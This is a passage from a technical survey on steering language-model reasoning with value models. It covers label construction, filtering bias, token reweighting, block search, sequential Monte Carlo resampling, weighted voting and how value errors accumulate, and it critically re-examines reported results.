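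### The training data of Value-Guided Search

The solutions in these experiments are fairly short. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied outcome labelling to reasoning models, which may write more than ten thousand tokens of working before they answer.

Wang and colleagues began with 94,000 problems from the public dataset OpenR1-Math. They removed multiple-choice questions, questions in several parts, problems that depend on web links, and problems whose answers a program could not reliably parse, which left about 50,000. For each problem, four models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters wrote 14 solutions in total, which they call roll-ins. They cut every roll-in at four random points and had the smallest model complete the text from each cut. This gave 56 labelled rollouts per problem, or 2.8 million in all. They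 then dropped the roughly 10% of problems on which all 56 rollouts had failed, which left 45,000 problems and 2.5 million rollouts.

Roll-ins from several models expose the value model to partial solutions that vary in style and quality. One fixed model generates all the completions, so every label reflects the same policy's success probability. The loss therefore covers only the completion tokens, with the roll-in as context. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter value model took 24 hours on 128 GPUs.

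Each answer is labeled right, wrong or unfinished. The models stop at 16,384 tokens, and up to half of the small model's answers to the competition problems used for testing reach that limit. An unfinished answer gets a reward of 0, like a wrong one. The network predicts the probability of each label, and its probability for "right" is the estimate of p.

Wang and colleagues average the cross-entropy over the tokens of each rollout before averaging over rollouts. A long rollout therefore counts no more than a short one, which is sensible when all its tokens share one outcome. But this weighting also shifts predictions towards the outcome of the shorter rollouts. Suppose half the rollouts from a prefix succeed after 4,000 tokens and the other half run to 16,000 without finishing. Each token of a short rollout then has four times the weight of a token in a long one, so the prediction that minimises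 the loss at that prefix is 0.8, although the success probability p is 0.5. Wang and colleagues describe the ideal classifier as predicting p, which is exact only if a rollout's length is unrelated to its success.

Wang and colleagues wanted more cuts near the beginning of the roll-in, where predictions are harder, but their formula makes the probability of cutting at token i proportional to √i, which favors later cuts. Under this formula, the average cut falls 60% of the way through the roll-in, and only one cut in eight falls in the first quarter. Either the formula is misprinted or the data contain fewer early cuts than they intended.

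### What the filter removes

Dropping problems without a single success removes unsolvable questions and those with faulty answer keys, but it also removes hard problems whose rollouts all failed by chance. If each rollout on a problem succeeds 1% of the time and all 56 are independent, the filter would discard 0.99⁵⁶, or 57%, of such problems. Among those that remain, the labels show an average success rate of 0.01/0.43, or 2.3%, which is more than twice the true rate. Of problems with a 0.1% success rate, only about 5% survive, and their labels show an average of 1.8%.

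The 56 rollouts are not independent, though, because four of them share each roll-in. If the roll-in makes a fatal mistake early on, all four are likely to fail. If the four always had the same outcome, there would be only 14 independent draws, and the filter would discard 87% of the problems with a 1% success rate. The true figure lies between 57% and 87%. Roll-ins from the larger models can also raise the average success rate after the cuts well above what the small model would achieve from the prompt alone.

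This bias does only limited harm to steering. A problem with any successful rollout survives the filter, so filtering inflates the expected label of every sampled prefix of that problem by the same factor. The ratios between these expected labels stay correct, and under strong steering only the ratios matter. The inflated values would still mislead anyone using them to decide whether a problem is worth attempting. The value model also gets less training data from the hardest problems, where telling promising prefixes from hopeless ones would be most useful.

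Zhou and colleagues filter more strictly. They drop a problem if its 16 samples are all wrong or all right, which removes 85% of problems with a 1% success rate and 85% of those with a 99% success rate. Among the problems that remain, the average success rates observed in the samples are about 7% and 93%, respectively. Dropping the easy problems does little harm because there is little room to improve on them. Hard problems can be kept more often only by drawing more samples or starting from better prefixes.

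### Several rollouts for every step

An older approach runs many rollouts from each prefix. The best-known version, Math-Shepherd, was designed for training process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They split each solution into steps at the blank lines and had a model complete the solution eight times from every step. A step's "soft" label is the fraction of the eight completions that reach the right answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

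A ten-step solution therefore needs 80 completions. OmegaPRM, a later method, reduces this number by using binary search. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that OmegaPRM looks only for the first wrong step, so it need not evaluate every prefix. For 16 steps, halving the search range each time takes about four evaluations. Long reasoning traces are still a problem. Wang and colleagues note that one response can contain hundreds of line breaks, and it is unclear which of them separate steps.

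If three of eight completions succeed, the cross-entropy against a soft label of 3/8 equals the average cross-entropy against the single-outcome labels, three 1s and five 0s. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains a process reward model on soft labels and argues that uncertain estimates near 0.5 have a weaker influence on training. But a target of 0.5 may equally be an accurate estimate for a prefix where p really is 0.5, and the loss is the same in both cases.

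Hard labels change the target itself. With eight completions, a step gets the label 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁸

For small p this is about 8p, so the ratios between hard prefixes stay about the same. For larger p it levels off. A prefix with p = 0.3 already gets the label 1 in 94% of cases, and one with p = 0.9 practically always does. In the egg problem, the two possible first numbers have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, a ratio of 18. A value model trained on hard labels would predict about 1.00 and 0.34, a ratio of 3. Multiplying the token probabilities by these predictions, as in the simple rule, gives an 82% chance of choosing "24", compared with 96% using the true success probabilities.

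### Noise for one purpose, signal for another

Several papers treat rollout labels as unreliable. *SCAN* (2025), which also counts a step as right if any rollout succeeds, attributes the errors mainly to the limitations of the model that completes the solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that rollout labels depend on which model continues from a step, even though the step's correctness does not. A strong model may recover from a wrong step, and a weak one may fail after a right one. The paper uses a language model to detect when a rollout corrects an earlier mistake and adjust the labels, then lets the process reward model refine the remaining labels during training. It reports that this raises average F1, a measure of how well a model distinguishes right steps from wrong ones, by up to 27 points over training on the noisy labels.

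Zhang and colleagues compared rollout labels with labels from a language model acting as judge and labels from people. They tested the resulting models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution, and on choosing the best of eight complete answers.

| Source of training labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's rollouts | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
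| Their own rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels do worst at finding errors, even with far more data. The order is almost reversed for choosing answers, but the differences are small, and majority voting over the same eight answers scores 66.2%, higher than all four. Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that models often reach right answers through flawed steps. A scorer that doesn't penalize such steps does well at choosing answers but badly at finding errors.

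In guided decoding, p depends by definition on the model that completes the solution. "Tom starts with 10" is a wrong step, and a process reward model should give it 0. Its success probability is 0.05 because the reference policy sometimes corrects the mistake. Wang and colleagues show a similar case from a competition problem about moving a digit out of a square root. The value model gave 0.337 to a block whose algebra was based on a misreading of the problem. They take this as a sign that serious mistakes are hard to detect inside coherent text. The score could also be a fair estimate of how often the model recovers, and only more rollouts from that block would show which explanation is right.

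The low ProcessBench scores are therefore weak evidence against using rollout labels to train value models. A better reason for concern is that the model that completes the training solutions may differ from the model being steered. Feng and colleagues compared two value models for guiding the same seven-billion-parameter generator on MATH problems. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's data, which came from a different generator, guided it less well than the one trained on the generator's own samples. The two value models also differed in their labels and loss, so the mismatch may not account for the whole gap.

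Zhang and colleagues' comparison of hard and soft labels has a similar confound. The two did about equally well before filtering. When the researchers kept only the solutions on which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was, the models trained on hard labels were clearly better at finding errors. But the hard-label models were trained with cross-entropy and the soft-label models with squared error, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. The comparison also concerns step correctness, for which a yes-or-no label is the natural target.

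### Ranking and calibration

A value model can rank prefixes well and still give wrong probabilities. It is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of rollouts succeed from the prefixes it scores at 0.3. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) measures both ranking and calibration on GSM8K for diffusion language models, which refine a whole block of text over several passes instead of writing strictly from left to right. As in the methods above, every block boundary is labeled with the outcome of the finished answer. Adjusting all the scores with a single correction curve keeps their order, so it cannot improve the ranking. According to the paper, it also does not guarantee calibration at each block.

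How much this matters depends on how the procedure uses the scores. Picking the candidate with the highest value requires only a correct ranking. Multiplying token probabilities by the values also requires correct ratios, at least among candidates at the same position. Applying a fixed threshold requires accurate probabilities. In the diffusion experiments, regenerating a block instead of continuing raised the success rate from 13.9% to 26.1% on 115 partial answers with scores below 0.1. Those scores were probably too low, given the 13.9% success rate from continuing, but they were still useful for finding answers worth revising.

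## Steering generation: token reweighting, block search and resampling

A value model only estimates p, so a generation procedure has to use those estimates to produce a better answer. The procedures differ mainly in how often they use the value model. Token reweighting uses it at every token, while block search uses it to compare candidates after the reference policy has generated thousands of tokens. Resampling keeps a population of partial solutions and, after each reasoning step, copies the promising ones and drops others.

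### Reweighting every token

Token reweighting applies the exact steering weight directly. It takes a prompt, the reference policy, a value model and a value of η.

1. The reference policy computes the probabilities of the next token.
2. The value model estimates p for the prefix with each candidate token appended.
3. The program multiplies each candidate's probability by 1 + p(e^(1/η) − 1), rescales the results and draws one token.
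4. It appends that token and repeats until the answer ends.

The output is a single answer. The amount of computation depends on how many candidates the value model scores. A value model with one billion parameters needs about an eighth as much computation to score one candidate as a reference policy with eight billion parameters needs to generate one token. Scoring 20 candidates at every position would therefore add 2.5 times the computation of plain generation.

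Zhou and colleagues tested this on models from the Llama 3 family, using one-billion-parameter value models and η = 0.1. They compared their method, Q♯, with the older rule from Controlled Decoding, which uses exp(p/η) as the weight. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single answer, and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Reference policy and test | Unguided | Older rule | Q♯ | KL, older rule | KL, Q♯ |
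|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ is slightly more accurate than the older rule in every row. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so a lead of 0.6 points is about eight problems, and the lead of 1.4 points in the last row is seven problems out of 500. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of roughly 1 point on GSM8K and 2 on MATH. The two rules differ much more clearly in divergence, since the older rule moves two to three times as far from the reference policy with no gain in accuracy. This pattern is expected because, with 0/1 rewards, the two rules differ only in strength.

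Zhou and colleagues also varied η on held-out GSM8K problems. As η shrank, the older rule's divergence grew rapidly and its accuracy eventually fell below that of the unguided model, while Q♯ stayed stable. This is probably because the older rule is more sensitive to errors in p. It weights by exp(p/η), so the ratio between two weights can grow without limit as η shrinks, which magnifies any error. Under the exact rule, that ratio never exceeds the ratio between the two estimates of p, however small η is.

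A small value model can also guide a much larger reference policy. The one-billion-parameter value model raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a three-billion-parameter one raised it to 64.1%. The older Llama 3 70B gained less, going from 45.6% to 46.4% with the smaller value model and 46.7% with the larger, an improvement of at most six problems. Its majority-vote accuracy over eight answers fell slightly, from 55.6% to 55.5% and 55.3% respectively.

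### What exact values would have achieved

These gains are far smaller than the theory allows. With exact values and η = 0.1, guided decoding would raise the solve rate on a problem from 1% under the reference policy to 99.5%.

Majority voting gives a rough lower bound on how many problems guidance with exact values could solve. Without guidance, Llama 3.1 8B solves 57.0% of the MATH problems by majority vote over eight answers. At least one of the eight answers was right on each of those problems, so p is unlikely to be below 1% on many of them. Guidance with exact values would therefore solve nearly all of them with a single answer, plus others where the right answer was outvoted. Q♯ solved 46.7%. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the bound is 85.8%, and Q♯ solved 78.4%. Zhou and colleagues sampled all these answers with the same temperature and cut-off for improbable tokens, so the sampling settings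 can't explain the gaps. Errors in the estimated p are the most plausible cause.

The divergence figures support this. For a problem with p = 0.44, the filtered model is always right and diverges from the reference model by 0.82 nats. On MATH, Q♯ diverged by 8.69 nats and gained 2.8 points. At η = 0.1, the penalty for that divergence is 0.87 and the gain in success probability is 0.028, so the guided model scores worse than the unguided one on the objective that Q♯ is meant to maximise. The same is true of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, where the gain is 0.093 and the penalty is 0.265. An exact policy could never score below the reference policy. The calculation assumes that the reported divergences are totals over a whole answer. If they are, most of the steering changed the text without making it more likely to be right.

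The predicted improvement does appear where p is easy to learn. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central node and the model must write the path that ends at a given goal. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model to pick the first node at random and follow that path to its end, so with five paths it succeeds a fifth of the time. After the first node, success is either almost certain or almost impossible, and a value model only has to distinguish these cases. At η = 0.1, both steering rules should therefore choose the right node more than 99.9% of the time. In the experiment, both came close to perfect accuracy on new graphs.

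### Searching over blocks

Wang and colleagues suggest that querying an imperfect value model at every token may compound its errors. Their method, Value-Guided Search, instead compares blocks of 4,096 tokens. It is a form of beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the best. Its inputs are a prompt, a generator, a value model, a budget of N answers and a width w, the number of continuations sampled from each partial answer.

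1. The generator writes N first blocks independently.
2. The value model scores all N partial answers, and the program keeps the best N/w.
3. The generator writes w new blocks after each of these, which brings the number back to N, and the program returns to the scoring step.
4. When all the answers are finished, a *weighted vote* picks the result. Each distinct final answer receives the sum of the value model's scores for the solutions that end in it, and the highest total wins.

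Wang and colleagues use a width of 2, so the program discards half of the blocks in every round. A budget of 256 then produces about as much text as 256 independent answers, but only 128 finished answers for the vote. For larger budgets, they split the search into several smaller ones that run separately, so that a few early blocks with high scores can't displace all the others. They then combine all the resulting answers in one vote.

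The generators are reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1 model. Wang and colleagues tested them on two American high-school competitions, AIME and HMMT, using two years of each and 30 problems per year. The next table compares block search with majority voting at the same number of generated answers. The last four columns show the difference in points for each competition and year.

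| Generator and budget | Majority vote | Block search | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, N = 256 | 39.7 | 45.7 | +1.0 | +7.8 | +7.0 | +8.5 |
| 7B, N = 128 | 50.5 | 56.4 | +5.1 | +2.9 | +8.1 | +7.3 |
| 14B, N = 64 | 59.6 | 61.0 | +6.1 | −7.4 | +6.1 | +1.0 |

The first version's abstract gives a budget of 64 for the 45.7% result, but its results table and main text give 256. The abstract that Wang and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 omits both the result and the budget.

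Wang and colleagues also used AIME 2024 to choose the value model's checkpoint and study the search settings, so its results should be considered separately. Without AIME 2024, block search's average gain over majority voting is 7.8 points for the 1.5B model and 6.1 for the 7B model, so tuning on that benchmark does not explain those gains. For the 14B model, the gain disappears, as block search averages 52.5% and majority voting 52.6%.

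The value model may fit the larger generator less well because it learned to predict the 1.5B model's p, not the 14B model's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the 14B model's reasoning may lie outside the value model's training distribution and recommend training new value models on rollouts from similarly capable generators. The budget also falls as the generator grows, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

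They also note that the guided 14B model scores 61.0%, which matches the 60.8% for a single answer from the full DeepSeek-R1. But by their own estimates, generating 64 answers with the 14B model takes about 24 times as much computation as generating one with R1.

### The cost of scoring a block

Wang and colleagues calculate that the value model uses 0.024% as much computation as the generator when both have 1.5 billion parameters. They count one token per block for the value model, but a separate transformer has to process every token in a block before it can score the end of it. For a full answer of 16,384 tokens, that takes about 49 trillion operations, as many as the 1.5B generator needs to write the answer. This is about a fifth of the computation the 7B generator needs and a tenth of what the 14B one needs.

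These figures overstate the extra time, because a transformer can process existing text in parallel but must generate new text one token at a time. Still, the equal-budget comparison counts only generated answers. For the 1.5B model, a majority vote over nearly 512 answers would be closer to equal computation.

### Why block search steers gently

A block search of width 2 can't change the distribution of answers much, even with exact values. Since the program keeps half of the partial answers in each round, it can at most double the expected share of any one of them. Answers have at most four blocks, so no finished answer can become more than 2⁴ = 16 times as likely as under the generator alone. If the generator solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, the search can raise that to at most 1.6%. Token reweighting with exact values at η = 0.1 would raise it to 96%.

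Shorter blocks and larger widths both make selection stronger. Wang and colleagues tried block lengths from 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024, and accuracy declined when blocks were shorter than 4,096. A width of 2 was best at every budget they tried. Larger widths may do worse partly because they leave fewer finished answers for the vote (only 32 when N = 256 and w = 8). But the decline with shorter blocks at a fixed width is hard to explain without errors in the value estimates. With exact values and a 0/1 reward, more frequent comparisons should improve accuracy. When the estimates have errors, each extra comparison is another opportunity to drop a good partial answer.

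Choosing blocks by value improves accuracy. When Wang and colleagues chose the blocks at random but kept the rest of the procedure, including the weighted vote, accuracy was lower across the budgets. A mixture of guided and random searches fell roughly in between. However, most of the improvement over majority voting comes from weighting the final vote. Majority voting reaches 39.7%, weighted voting over 256 independent answers from the 1.5B model reaches 43.2% without any search, and adding the search raises accuracy to 45.7%. Weighting the votes therefore accounts for 3.5 points of the improvement and the search for 2.5. The reported standard deviations for the two guided results are 1.0 and 1.4 points, so the search's contribution is uncertain.

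Some of that contribution may come from finishing on time. Guided answers average 11,219 tokens, against 12,793 for the unguided 1.5B model. Since unfinished answers count as failures in its training data, the value model should score blocks higher if they lead to an early conclusion. Its scores for two blocks on an AIME 2025 divisibility problem are consistent with this. A block that reduced the problem to finding the divisors of 39 scored 0.998, while the rejected block, which went on to try small numbers one after another, scored 0.395. However, direct reasoning is more likely to be correct as well as to fit within the length limit, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

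### A preference-style scorer on the same answers

Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model on pairs of answers from their mathematics data, which is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether a preference-style objective suits right-or-wrong tasks. Each pair consists of a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, and the usual reward-model loss becomes

−ln σ(f(right) − f(wrong))

where f is the score and σ the logistic function. This is called a Bradley-Terry loss, after the statistical model of paired comparisons behind it. Wang and colleagues then used the resulting scores in the same weighted vote and block search as the value model's, along with two process reward models from earlier work. The table shows average accuracy for the 1.5B generator with a budget of 256.

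| Scorer | Weighted vote only | Block search and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| Bradley-Terry model, 1.5B | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| Math-Shepherd process reward model, 7B | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math process reward model, 7B | 39.8 | 40.2 |

Majority voting without a scorer gives 39.7%. The Bradley-Terry model was trained only on complete answers, yet using it for block search gives better results than using it for weighted voting. A model trained with a preference-style objective therefore seems able to guide unfinished reasoning, though less well than a value model trained to predict success.

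However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. The Bradley-Terry model was trained on about 122,000 pairs for one pass, while the value model was trained on 2.5 million rollouts for up to five, so much of the 3.4-point difference could come from the amount of data. The experiment also provides little evidence about human preferences, because a checker decided which answer in each pair was better.

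Because Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary scale, Wang and colleagues had to pass them through the logistic function before using them as voting weights. Until they did, accuracy did not improve well with larger budgets. A value model's output needs no such conversion because it is already a probability.

The two process reward models barely improve on majority voting, and adding search changes little. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the reasoning traces differ too much from the text these models were trained on. If so, this mismatch, rather than step scoring itself, explains the poor results.

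### Resampling partial solutions

Beam search always drops the lowest-scoring partial answers, so one bad estimate can permanently eliminate a solution. Resampling drops partial answers at random, and those with lower values are less likely to survive. Feng and colleagues adapted one version, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, to mathematics, building on Zhao and colleagues' general framework. Their method takes a prompt, a generator, a value model and the number M of solutions to develop together.

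1. The generator adds one reasoning step to each of the M partial solutions.
2. The value model estimates p for each, and the program computes the weight √(p after the step / p before it).
3. The program draws M partial solutions from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to these weights. Some now appear several times and others vanish.
4. The cycle repeats, and a weighted vote over the finished solutions gives the answer.

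Suppose four partial solutions to the same problem have estimated success probabilities of 0.64, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04 after the first step. Their weights are proportional to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the next population will contain on average 1.8, 1.3, 0.4 and 0.4 copies of them. Beam search with a width of 2 would keep only the first two.

Feng and colleagues generated 40 solutions at a time and collected 240 for the vote. They did not resample during the first 50 tokens and allowed at most five rounds of resampling. The procedure generates about as much text as ordinary voting, but it also has to run the value model. It can be slower because solutions with short steps have to wait for those with longer steps before each round.

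### Why the weight is the square root of p

Feng and colleagues draw each step from the unmodified generator because the exact target distribution is intractable for a step of many tokens. They prove that in this case, weighting a partial solution by the square root of p works better than weighting it by p, which is the right weight when each step comes from the exact target distribution. The following simplified version of the argument considers a single round of resampling.

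Let ψ(s) be the weight for a prefix s. After resampling, the population contains s in proportion to π₀(s)ψ(s), and the reference policy then completes each solution. Since the procedure has made s more common by a factor of ψ(s), each right answer that follows from s should count for 1/ψ(s) in the final tally, so that the totals stay unbiased. Wrong answers count for 0. With the proper scaling, the variance of one solution's contribution is

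E[ψ(s)] · E[p(s)/ψ(s)] − (E[p(s)])²

where the averages run over prefixes from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the first two averages is at least (E[√p(s)])², and it reaches that minimum when ψ(s) is proportional to √p(s). Repeating the argument backwards from the end of the solution gives the same weight at every step.

The result depends on the reward being 0 or 1, as it is with a checker. The variance involves the average of the squared reward, which equals p because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. With a graded reward, the best weight would be the square root of the average squared reward, which a value model trained to predict the average reward does not predict.

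The table shows the effect in the egg problem if the program resamples after the first number, when p is 0.9 for "24" and 0.05 for "10".

| Weight | Share of right answers | Variance of a contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 0.25 |
| √p | 78% | 0.12 |
| p | 87% | 0.25 |

Weighting by p yields the most right answers, but the tally is as noisy as it would be without resampling, because the few successes that follow from "10" must each be weighted heavily. Weighting by √p halves the variance, so it is the best choice for an accurate tally. It may also help when the value model makes mistakes, since an estimate that is ten times too low cuts a solution's weight by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10. Feng and colleagues found that √p gave better results than p on MATH for one of their two generators.

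### Results of resampling

Those generators are Llemma-7B and DeepSeek-7B, which Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned on step-by-step solutions. All figures below are for 240 sampled solutions per problem. The second row shows the best of three weighted votes that use scoring models without resampling.

| Method | Llemma, GSM8K | Llemma, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
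| Majority vote | 72.5 | 41.2 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Best weighted vote | 79.2 | 43.6 | 89.5 | 55.2 |
| Resampling, majority vote | 78.1 | 44.2 | 89.5 | 55.6 |
| Resampling, weighted vote | 80.4 | 46.4 | 91.7 | 60.8 |

The comparison between the two majority votes shows the effect of resampling most clearly, since neither uses a scorer to choose the final answer. Resampling adds 2.8 to 5.6 points. The full method beats the best weighted vote by 1.2 to 5.6 points, but the two use different scoring models, so that difference reflects both the scorer and the resampling. The MATH figures come from 500 problems, so a 3-point difference there is 15 problems.

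Results also depend on what the scorer predicts. When Feng and colleagues used a process reward model's judgement of each step's correctness as the weight, guidance did not improve the results. Their explanation is that step correctness does not account for how likely the generator is to finish the solution.

These experiments steered only open models released between 2023 and early 2025. Most have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none has more than 70 billion. The gains above may not carry over to stronger models, which make fewer mistakes on the same problems and whose longer reasoning may be harder for a small value model to score.

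### Choosing among the finished answers

Block search and resampling both end with several finished answers, which the value model can also score. The simplest way to choose one is best-of-N, but weighted voting usually does better because it relies less on any single score.

With many samples, an answer's total in a weighted vote is roughly proportional to its frequency times the average score of the solutions that reach it. Suppose a generator reaches the right answer 20% of the time with an average score of 0.6, and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time with an average score of 0.3. Majority voting picks the wrong answer, but the weighted vote picks the right one because 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 is greater than 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Errors in individual scores largely average out, and wrong solutions often split their votes among different answers.

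Best-of-N does no such averaging, so a larger budget can make its choice worse. If 1% of wrong solutions score higher than any right solution, a set of eight wrong solutions has an 8% chance of including at least one of them, and a set of 200 has an 87% chance. Wang and colleagues found that weighted voting beat best-of-N at every budget they tested.

Zhou and colleagues used the Q♯ value model to score eight complete answers, generated with and without guidance. The GSM8K figures are for Llama 3 8B, and the MATH figures are for Llama 3.1 8B.

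| Choice among eight answers | GSM8K, unguided | GSM8K, guided | MATH, unguided | MATH, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 85.9 | 86.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Majority vote | 85.8 | 88.1 | 57.0 | 60.1 |
| Weighted vote | 88.5 | 89.2 | 59.2 | 60.6 |

On MATH, choosing the answer with the highest score does worse than ignoring the scores. The weighted vote is best in every column, but it reduces the benefit of guidance to 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH, and both differences could be due to chance. A user who already samples eight answers and scores them with a value model gains little here from also steering each token.

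Voting needs final answers that software can compare. Two correct proofs or programs seldom match word for word, so voting may have no matching answers to count. Zhou and colleagues point out that best-of-N remains usable then. On MATH, best-of-N still raised accuracy from 43.9% for a single unguided answer to 54.0%.

The way step scores enter the vote also matters. Feng and colleagues tried multiplying the estimated values of all steps, which favours short solutions. If every step has a value of 0.9, a five-step solution scores 0.59 and a ten-step solution scores 0.35. Taking the lowest step value worked better, and using only the final score worked better still.

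In Zhou and colleagues' table, guidance adds almost nothing when the highest-scoring answer is selected. Wang and colleagues also saw no benefit from block search when they chose the final answer by best-of-N instead of a weighted vote. A likely reason is that the same value model both guides generation and scores the finished answers. A wrong answer produced under guidance has usually received high scores along the way, so the model is unlikely to give it a low score at the end.

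## How value errors build up over a long answer

Token reweighting uses the value model at every token, so a 10,000-token answer involves 10,000 choices, each based on slightly wrong estimates. Block search with 4,096-token blocks makes at most three choices for the same answer, or four for an answer of 16,384 tokens. An error that hardly matters in one choice can move the finished answers far from the target when it recurs at every choice.

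### Three letters, one of them forbidden

Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a toy problem. The reference policy writes H letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and an answer is right if it contains no c. After h letters without a c, the success probability is (2/3)^(H−h). The filtered model (the reference policy conditioned on a right answer) therefore writes a and b equally often.

Now suppose the value model is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. Under strong steering, token reweighting then chooses a with probability

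(1 + ε)/(2 + ε) ≈ 1/2 + ε/4

Over H letters, the expected number of a's rises by about εH/4. The standard deviation of that number is only √H/2, so the shift equals about ε√H/2 standard deviations and becomes more conspicuous as answers get longer. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the damage by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. They prove that it grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it reaches a constant. The exact distances for this example are:

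| Value error ε | 4 decisions | 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.98 |

No other pattern of errors of this size can be much worse. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, each decision adds at most ½ · (ln(1 + ε))² to the KL divergence from the target. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance over H decisions to ½ · √H · ln(1 + ε), which is 0.50 for a 1% error over 10,000 decisions. The general bound in the paper grows in proportion to H, which makes it too loose to be informative at this length.

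All the answers in this example are still right, because the value model gives every prefix containing c a value of 0. The errors change the mix of right answers without lowering accuracy. Accuracy falls when the value model gives a value slightly above 0 to a prefix that can't lead to a right answer. Suppose it rated a prefix ending in c at one ten-thousandth of the value of one ending in a or b. Each decision would then have only a 0.005% chance of producing a c, but about 0.02% of four-letter answers and 39% of 10,000-letter answers would contain at least one. Low estimates after the first c could not fix the answer, because token reweighting compares only continuations of the same prefix, and by then they all contain the c.

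Errors build up only when the value estimates are inconsistent with one another. In a consistent value model, each prefix's value equals the average value of its continuations, weighted by their reference probabilities. Such a model is the exact value model for some slightly different reward, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that its errors do not build up with length. A value defined through the ratio of two language models' probabilities is automatically consistent, but a separately trained network that predicts outcomes usually isn't.

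### A mistake noticed one step late

In the second example, the reference policy generates H binary digits at random, the reward is the share of 1s, and η is 1/H. Under the exact target, about 73% of digits are 1s. The value model returns the correct value of the prefix, but one digit late. Both candidates for the next digit therefore get the same score, and token reweighting reproduces the reference policy, with 50% 1s. The value model's score reflects each choice one digit later, when a left-to-right procedure can no longer change it.

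This example uses a graded reward. For a 0/1 reward, Rohatgi and colleagues built a parity task in which digits come in groups of four or five. The last digit of each group is 1 if the earlier ones contain an odd number of 1s, and an answer is right only if every group ends in 0. The second-to-last digit decides whether a group is right, but judging that digit requires computing a parity, which is hard for neural networks to learn. Once the last digit is written, the value model only has to check whether it is 0. If the model has learned only this easier check, token reweighting gets each group right half the time, so it gets all ten groups of a ten-group answer right about once in a thousand attempts. Scoring whole groups as blocks would avoid this problem, since a mistake is easy to detect once its group is complete.

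Similarly, a mathematical solution might assume that a number is even when it must be odd, and reach a contradiction only many lines later. The true success probability drops as soon as the reference policy makes the mistake, but a value model that cannot detect the mistake will not lower its estimate until the contradiction appears.

There is little direct evidence on how common this is. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports that 1,584 of 4,550 attempts at AIME competition problems contain phrases such as "Wait" or "I made a mistake". These phrases suggest that models often reconsider earlier work, but they may also be a habit of style, and a value model might not detect the same errors as the generator. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which trains a process reward model from final outcomes, gives error estimates after each step for individual solutions. In one, the first error is using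 the number 2 twice when the problem requires distinct integers, which a good value model could detect immediately. A better test would measure, over many solutions, how far the text continues after a mistake before the value model's estimate falls.

### A random walk that can erase

VGB, the algorithm Rohatgi and colleagues propose, can undo earlier choices. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree, with the prompt at the root and complete answers at the ends of the branches. Writing a token moves the algorithm one step away from the root, and erasing the latest token moves it one step back.

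1. The walk starts at the bare prompt.
2. At each step, it stays where it is with probability 1/2. This pause is a technical device that ensures the walk settles into a long-run distribution.
3. Otherwise, each possible next token gets a weight equal to its reference probability times the estimated value of the resulting prefix. Erasing the latest token gets a weight equal to the estimated value of the current prefix. The program draws one of these moves in proportion to the weights.
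4. After a fixed number of steps, the program returns the current text if it is a complete answer, and otherwise starts again.

In the egg problem, suppose the value model rates "Tom starts with 10" at 0.5 instead of 0.05 but is right about every other prefix. Token reweighting would choose "10" 27% of the time and then have to continue from it. VGB might choose it too, but its next move would erase "10" with 91% probability, because erasing would have a weight of 0.5 and all the continuations together would have a weight of 0.05.

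The long-run distribution over complete answers is right even when the values inside the tree are wrong. To see why, give the link between a prefix and the same prefix without its last token a weight equal to

(reference probability of the longer prefix) × (its estimated value)

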